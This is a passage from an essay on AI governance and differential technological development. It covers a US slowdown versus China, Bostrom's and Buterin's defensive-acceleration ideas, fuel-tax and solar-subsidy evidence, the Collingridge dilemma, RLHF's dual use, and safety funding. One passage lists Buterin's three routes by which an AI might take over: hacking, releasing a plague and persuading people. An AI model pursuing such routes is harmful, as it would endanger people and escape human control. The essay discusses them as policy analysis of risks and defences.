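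One of Amodei's proposals would make an agreement with China harder. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he wants to restrict China's access to advanced chips and chipmaking equipment while seeking its cooperation. These restrictions would protect the American lead during a slowdown, but Chinese officials could easily conclude, as Soviet officials did about the Baruch Plan, that the United States wants rules that will keep it ahead.

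The United States may have room to slow down without an agreement. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six or seven months behind American developers and would be 13 or 14 months behind if they couldn't learn from them. If American companies held back each new model for an extra six months of testing, Chinese companies would wait about six months longer for models to copy, and the gap might hardly change. Limiting American companies' compute would shrink their lead but probably not eliminate it.

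ChinaTalk's estimate weakens the common claim that any American slowdown would let China take the lead. It applies best to a limited slowdown, because a long halt would give Chinese researchers time to make advances on their own. Holding back finished models would delay access for the public and foreign rivals, but American companies could still develop stronger models in private as quickly as before.

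## Can technology be steered without being stopped?

A charity that wants a vaccine sooner can pay for it, without the cooperation a company needs when it wants its rivals to slow down. Some supporters of steering technology this way turned to it because they thought stopping technology was hopeless.

### Protection first

Bostrom's 2002 paper *Existential Risks* introduced the term "differential technological development" for the policy of developing protective technologies first. Bostrom had discussed the paper with Joy, but his starting position was closer to Kurzweil's. He thought people probably could not prevent a feasible technology with large commercial potential, at least if it needs no rare materials or large factories. But he believed they could affect how fast technologies arrive, and perhaps in what order. In biology, he wanted to speed up vaccines, sensors and protective gear,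 and to delay biological weapons for as long as possible.

In *Notes on Differential Technological Development* (2024), the physicist Michael Nielsen says he thinks Bostrom gives up on bans too easily. He points out that people benefit from locks even though locks don't stop a determined burglar. Bostrom accepts that an imperfect ban may be enough for ozone-destroying chemicals, but he worries about machines that copy themselves in the wild, because a single breach could be fatal.

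How much faster protection has to come depends on how near the danger is. Suppose that a technique for making a virus is $D$ years away, and that a vaccine is $P$ years away at current spending. For the vaccine to arrive in time, research on it must go $P/D$ times as fast. If four times the money only doubles the pace, as Gan assumed for compute in AI research, funders have to multiply their spending by

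$$\left(\frac{P}{D}\right)^2.$$

If the virus is four years away and the vaccine six, defenders need 2.25 times the money to finish in time. If the virus is only one year away, they need 36 times, which laboratories probably couldn't spend usefully. Delaying the virus by two years would reduce that to four times. So when time is short, even a modest delay can determine whether defenders are able to win the race.

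*Differential technology development* (Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues, 2022) turned Bostrom's idea into a principle for research funders and regulators. It distinguishes risk-increasing technologies from three kinds of risk-reducing ones. A safety technology makes the dangerous technology itself less harmful, a defensive technology limits the damage without changing the dangerous technology, and a substitute provides similar benefits at less risk. For coal power, examples would be equipment that captures carbon dioxide, sea walls, and solar panels. The paper concludes that the principle can be useful even late in the spread of a harmful technology. Solar panels support this, since they became cheap only after people had been burning coal for centuries. The journal version, *Risk-sensitive innovation* (Sandbrink and colleagues, 2024), discusses delaying or halting risk-increasing technologies,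 so this kind of steering can include some stopping.

### Defences that work whoever is in charge

*Differential technological development*, an online introduction to the idea, quotes Bostrom's later remark that it also matters who develops a technology and in what context. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, cares about this more than Bostrom does. Bostrom listed surveillance among the technologies worth promoting because it makes rules easier to enforce, but Buterin distrusts anything that gives a central authority more power.

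Buterin first made his case in an essay that Fortune (2023) describes as a response to a manifesto by the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen. The Center for AI Safety summarises the essay as enthusiastic about most technology but worried about AI, and in favour of building defences instead of giving governments control of AI. Buterin (2025) develops the programme in *d/acc*, short for decentralised and democratic, differential defensive acceleration. The programme covers physical defence, biology, computer security, and protection against manipulation. Buterin argues that free societies do best where defence is easy, and he expects a period of war and then rule by the strongest where attack is easy.

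He imagines a pandemic in 2042. Filtered air has already cut transmission, people carry pocket devices that detect the virus, and the outbreak ends although only 60% of people follow the advice to wear masks and stay home when infected. Some invented numbers show how this could work. Suppose each infected person would normally infect three others, and filtered air halves this to 1.5. If 60% of people follow the advice and so pass on 80% fewer infections, the average falls to

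$$1.5 \times (1 - 0.6 \times 0.8) = 0.78,$$

and each round of infections is smaller than the last. Joy had warned that the few replicators that slipped past a defence would soon restore their old numbers. That is true if the defence acts once. A defence that keeps each replicator from producing more than one successor on average can let a good many through and still win.

Imperfect defences may not be enough against other threats. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) is pessimistic about relying on defences because they would have to be good enough against every weapon of mass destruction. Buterin himself names three ways an AI might take over: hacking computers, releasing a plague, and persuading people to trust it or distrust one another. If the defence against each had an independent 90% chance of holding, the chance that all three would hold is only 73%.

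The criticism that Buterin found most compelling was that strong AI may arrive before the defences do. He would begin with legal liability for the damage AI does, perhaps extending it to the owners of any equipment that an AI hacks into, to give them a reason to secure it. If that were not enough, he would go beyond steering and have industrial AI chips stop working unless three international bodies, at least one with no military ties, signed an approval every week. The same approval would cover every chip, so nobody could exempt an army. These bodies could withhold it to cut the world's available compute by 90% to 99% for a year or two.

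Buterin, the best-known advocate of defensive acceleration, would also like the option of a pause. He calls both measures stopgaps because he expects that whatever takes a supercomputer today will run on a laptop in about five years.

### What dearer fuel does to inventors

Sandbrink and Buterin rely on people who deliberately choose better technologies. The economist Daron Acemoglu has studied how prices can steer inventors who have no such aim. In his theory of directed technical change, firms invent where it is profitable. Improving a product is more profitable when it sells at a high price or to many customers, and easier when earlier inventors have already made progress on it. A tax or subsidy can therefore redirect invention, and the resulting inventions then help to keep it going in the new direction.

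In 2012 Acemoglu, Philippe Aghion and two colleagues applied the theory to clean and dirty energy. They found that if one can replace the other easily enough, governments need to intervene only until clean technology has caught up. Suppose that whichever technology researchers work on improves by 10% a year, and the dirty one starts twice as good. A subsidy that moves all researchers to clean technology has to last just over seven years. If the government waits five years while the dirty technology keeps improving, the subsidy has to last just over twelve.

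In a 2016 study, Aghion and other colleagues tested the theory on the car industry. They followed about 3,400 firms and individual inventors, and counted only inventions patented in Europe, Japan and the United States, to leave out trivial ones. Patents for electric, hybrid and hydrogen vehicles counted as clean, and patents for combustion engines as dirty. Fuel taxes differ between countries, so a carmaker that sells mainly in Italy faces different fuel prices from one that sells mainly in the United States. The study used these differences because much else changed between years of cheap and expensive fuel, so comparing those years alone would have proved little. Aghion and colleagues estimated the fuel price each firm faced from the countries where it had previously sought patents, then examined how its inventions changed when that price did.

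When fuel cost 10% more, firms produced about 10% more clean patents and about 6% fewer dirty ones. Firms that had already produced many dirty patents tended to keep producing them, which slowed the change. Aghion and colleagues calculated that after a lasting 40% rise in fuel prices, clean inventions would take about 15 years to catch up with dirty ones.

Subsidies helped make solar power cheap. Starting in 2000, Germany guaranteed owners of solar panels a high price for their electricity for 20 years, and other countries introduced similar schemes. Goksin Kavlak and two colleagues found in 2018 that the cost of panels had fallen by about 97% between 1980 and 2012, and attributed roughly 60% of the fall to policies that enlarged the market. The economist Todd Gerarden estimated that subsidies raised the number of panels installed worldwide by 49% between 2010 and 2015, not counting the effect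 of the cost savings they encouraged manufacturers to find. Countries that paid no subsidies also benefited, because manufacturers sell the same improved panels everywhere.

These results count against Kurzweil's view that an industry of many independent firms can't be controlled. Each carmaker responded to its own customers, so nobody had to direct the firms or get them to agree. The economic imperative that Kurzweil thought unstoppable therefore helped to change the industry's direction. Countries could also act without a world treaty, since a large market influences the foreign firms that sell there.

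But prices changed the mix of inventions without ending the dirty ones. Carmakers kept patenting combustion engines, and the world burned a record amount of coal in 2024 despite cheap solar panels. Changing the mix helps when harm grows with quantity, as it does with carbon dioxide, but it would help little if one dangerous machine were enough to cause a catastrophe.

A fuel tax is also unusually easy to match to the harm, because burning a litre of petrol releases a known amount of carbon dioxide. Nobody has a comparable measure of how dangerous an AI model is, so a tax on compute would fall equally on a model that designs medicines and one that designs weapons.

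### AI that helps workers

Acemoglu and the economist Simon Johnson applied the theory to AI and work in their book *Power and Progress* (2023). They argue that companies can build AI that either replaces people or makes them better at their jobs, and that current incentives favour replacement. Taxes are one reason. Acemoglu and two other colleagues had estimated that the United States taxed labour at 25% or more, but equipment and software at about 5% after the tax cuts of 2017.

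Suppose an employee costs \$50,000 before tax and a program that does the same work costs \$55,000. With a 25% tax on the employee and a 5% tax on the program, the employee costs \$62,500 and the program costs \$57,750, so the company buys the program even though it costs more before tax. Acemoglu and Johnson would make the tax rates more equal and pay for research on AI that helps people such as nurses and teachers.

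Their argument is plausible, but no study of AI and work is as good as the one on fuel prices. It may also be hard to tell the two kinds of AI apart. A model that helps a programmer write software this year may do her whole job next year, and the model's developer may not have intended either outcome.

### The trouble with asbestos

To steer a technology, somebody has to know which direction is safer while there is still time to act. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, explained why this is difficult in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). When a technology is new, people can change it easily, but they don't yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, so many jobs, buildings and habits depend on it that changing it is slow and expensive. This problem is called the Collingridge dilemma, and Hughes's work on technological momentum helps explain why technologies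 become so much harder to change over time.

Nielsen cites fire-resistant building materials as a clear example of technology that reduces risk. For much of the twentieth century, asbestos was one of the most popular of these materials. Its fibres cause cancer and other lung diseases, and the World Health Organization attributes more than 200,000 deaths a year to exposure at work. Much of it is still in walls and roofs, because removing it is expensive and releases dust. Ignorance was only part of the problem, since doctors had described asbestosis by the 1920s, decades before most countries restricted asbestos.

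The dilemma doesn't always apply. Governments could foresee the harm from blinding lasers because blinding was the weapon's purpose, and they banned the lasers before armies used them. For harms that are harder to foresee, Collingridge advised favoring technologies that are easy to correct and keeping alternatives available. By that standard, selling access to an AI model is better than publishing its parameters, because the company can still change or withdraw the model.

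### A safety method that sold chatbots

Even people who know what a technology does may disagree about whether it is safer, because many technologies are dual-use, meaning they can both protect and harm. According to Nielsen, critics of Reagan's missile shield feared that a country protected from retaliation would be more willing to strike first. Vaccines are usually defensive, but an army could spread a disease more safely after vaccinating its own side.

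Superintelligence is an even harder case. In 2002 Bostrom listed it among the technologies especially worth promoting. He reasoned that people would have to face its dangers sooner or later, and that it could shorten the time between the invention of dangerous nanotechnology and a defence against it. Nielsen objects that it might help attackers more than defenders. He suspects that few people would now count work on superintelligence as protective, and wonders whether people judge technologies by whichever danger is most discussed at the time. He recommends that several independent groups assess each line of work and reassess it at regular intervals.

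AI safety research has already produced a dual-use method. In 2017 Paul Christiano, Dario Amodei and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind published a way to train AI towards goals that are hard to write down. People choose the better of two results, a second model learns to predict their choices, and further training strengthens the behaviour that model scores highly. With about 900 choices, the researchers taught a simulated robot to do a backflip, which they would have found difficult to define in a program.

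The method was meant to help AI do what people want, which is also what customers pay for. In 2022 OpenAI used it on GPT-3, and people preferred answers from a version with 1.3 billion parameters to answers from the original 175-billion-parameter model. OpenAI then used it to train ChatGPT, whose success drew a rush of money and competitors into the field. Christiano argued in 2023 that simpler methods would have worked almost as well, so the research had not sped up AI very much. He may be right, but a funder in 2017 who wanted to pay only for safety would have had good reason to choose this work and no way to prevent its commercial benefits.

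### Which kinds of steering need inspectors

Barnett thinks steering AI takes largely the same monitoring as stopping it, except where governments would accept much less certainty, for instance by relying on liability or on companies' own safety reports. That exception is broader than it sounds, because some ways of steering technology require little monitoring of developers. Tax officials can collect fuel duty without inspecting carmakers' laboratories, and the German government paid solar producers according to how much electricity they generated. Anyone can fund a vaccine or a program that repairs software without knowing what a rival is doing.

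A government that wants to be sure nobody is going ahead with something dangerous has to monitor for it. Bostrom argued in a 2002 paper that if dangerous nanotechnology were about to spread, countries should limit its use until defences were ready, monitor compliance thoroughly and, as a last resort, use force against a country that refused to join. He called this regulation rather than a ban, but it would be no easier to enforce.

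Some delays depend more on people's motives than on inspectors. Grace suggests that a journal could check a dangerous result, announce that it existed and credit whoever found it first, but withhold the details. She notes that Leo Szilard and other physicists arranged something similar in the 1940s to keep their nuclear research from helping Germany. This wouldn't stop a company that never meant to publish, though.

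Liability also needs little monitoring in advance, but it works badly for the largest disasters. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of doing \$10 trillion of damage, and its developer is worth \$100 billion. The expected damage is \$100 billion, but the developer's expected loss is only \$1 billion, because it can't pay more than it has. It therefore has far too little reason to spend money on prevention. Buterin admits that liability would not reach armies, which he thinks are the most likely to cause a catastrophe with superintelligent AI.

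Buyers can enforce some safety standards themselves. If hospitals bought only software that had passed an independent security test, developers would have to pass the test to sell to them, and nobody would need to inspect the developers' chips. But such a standard covers only products for sale, not a model that a company uses only for its own research.

### Where the money has gone

Since 2025, governments and companies have paid for some work that fits these plans. In August 2025 DARPA finished a two-year competition for AI systems that find and repair flaws in software. The finalists' systems found 54 flaws that the organisers had planted and repaired 43 of them, at an average cost of about \$152 per task. They also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted. The 54 were more than three quarters of the planted flaws, compared with 37% found in the semi-final a year earlier. Language models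 improved a great deal during that year, so the prize money explains only part of the gain. In April 2026 Anthropic promised up to \$100 million of free use of its Mythos Preview model to organisations that would search important software for flaws.

According to 80,000 Hours, Buterin's essay on defensive acceleration inspired the startup incubator Entrepreneur First to launch a programme for companies that build defensive technology.

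Public money for making AI itself safer is small by comparison. The British government's AI Security Institute launched a fund for alignment research in July 2025 with about £15 million from several partners, and the fund had grown to about £27 million by February 2026. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic was spending that much on compute and infrastructure about every eight hours. The comparison is a little unfair, because much alignment research needs people more than chips, and Anthropic's spending includes its own safety work. In October 2025, the OpenAI Foundation, which controls OpenAI, promised \$25 billion for medical research and for making society more resilient to AI, but it didn't give a timetable or say how it would divide the money between the two.

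Spending on safety can grow without the field changing direction. If safety spending doubles while spending on everything else triples, the share that goes to safety falls by about a third. Nobody seems to have measured that share over time and worked out how it responds to policy, as Aghion and colleagues did for cars. This would be harder for AI, partly because companies don't publish much of their research and partly because a method like Christiano's would count as both safety work and other AI development.
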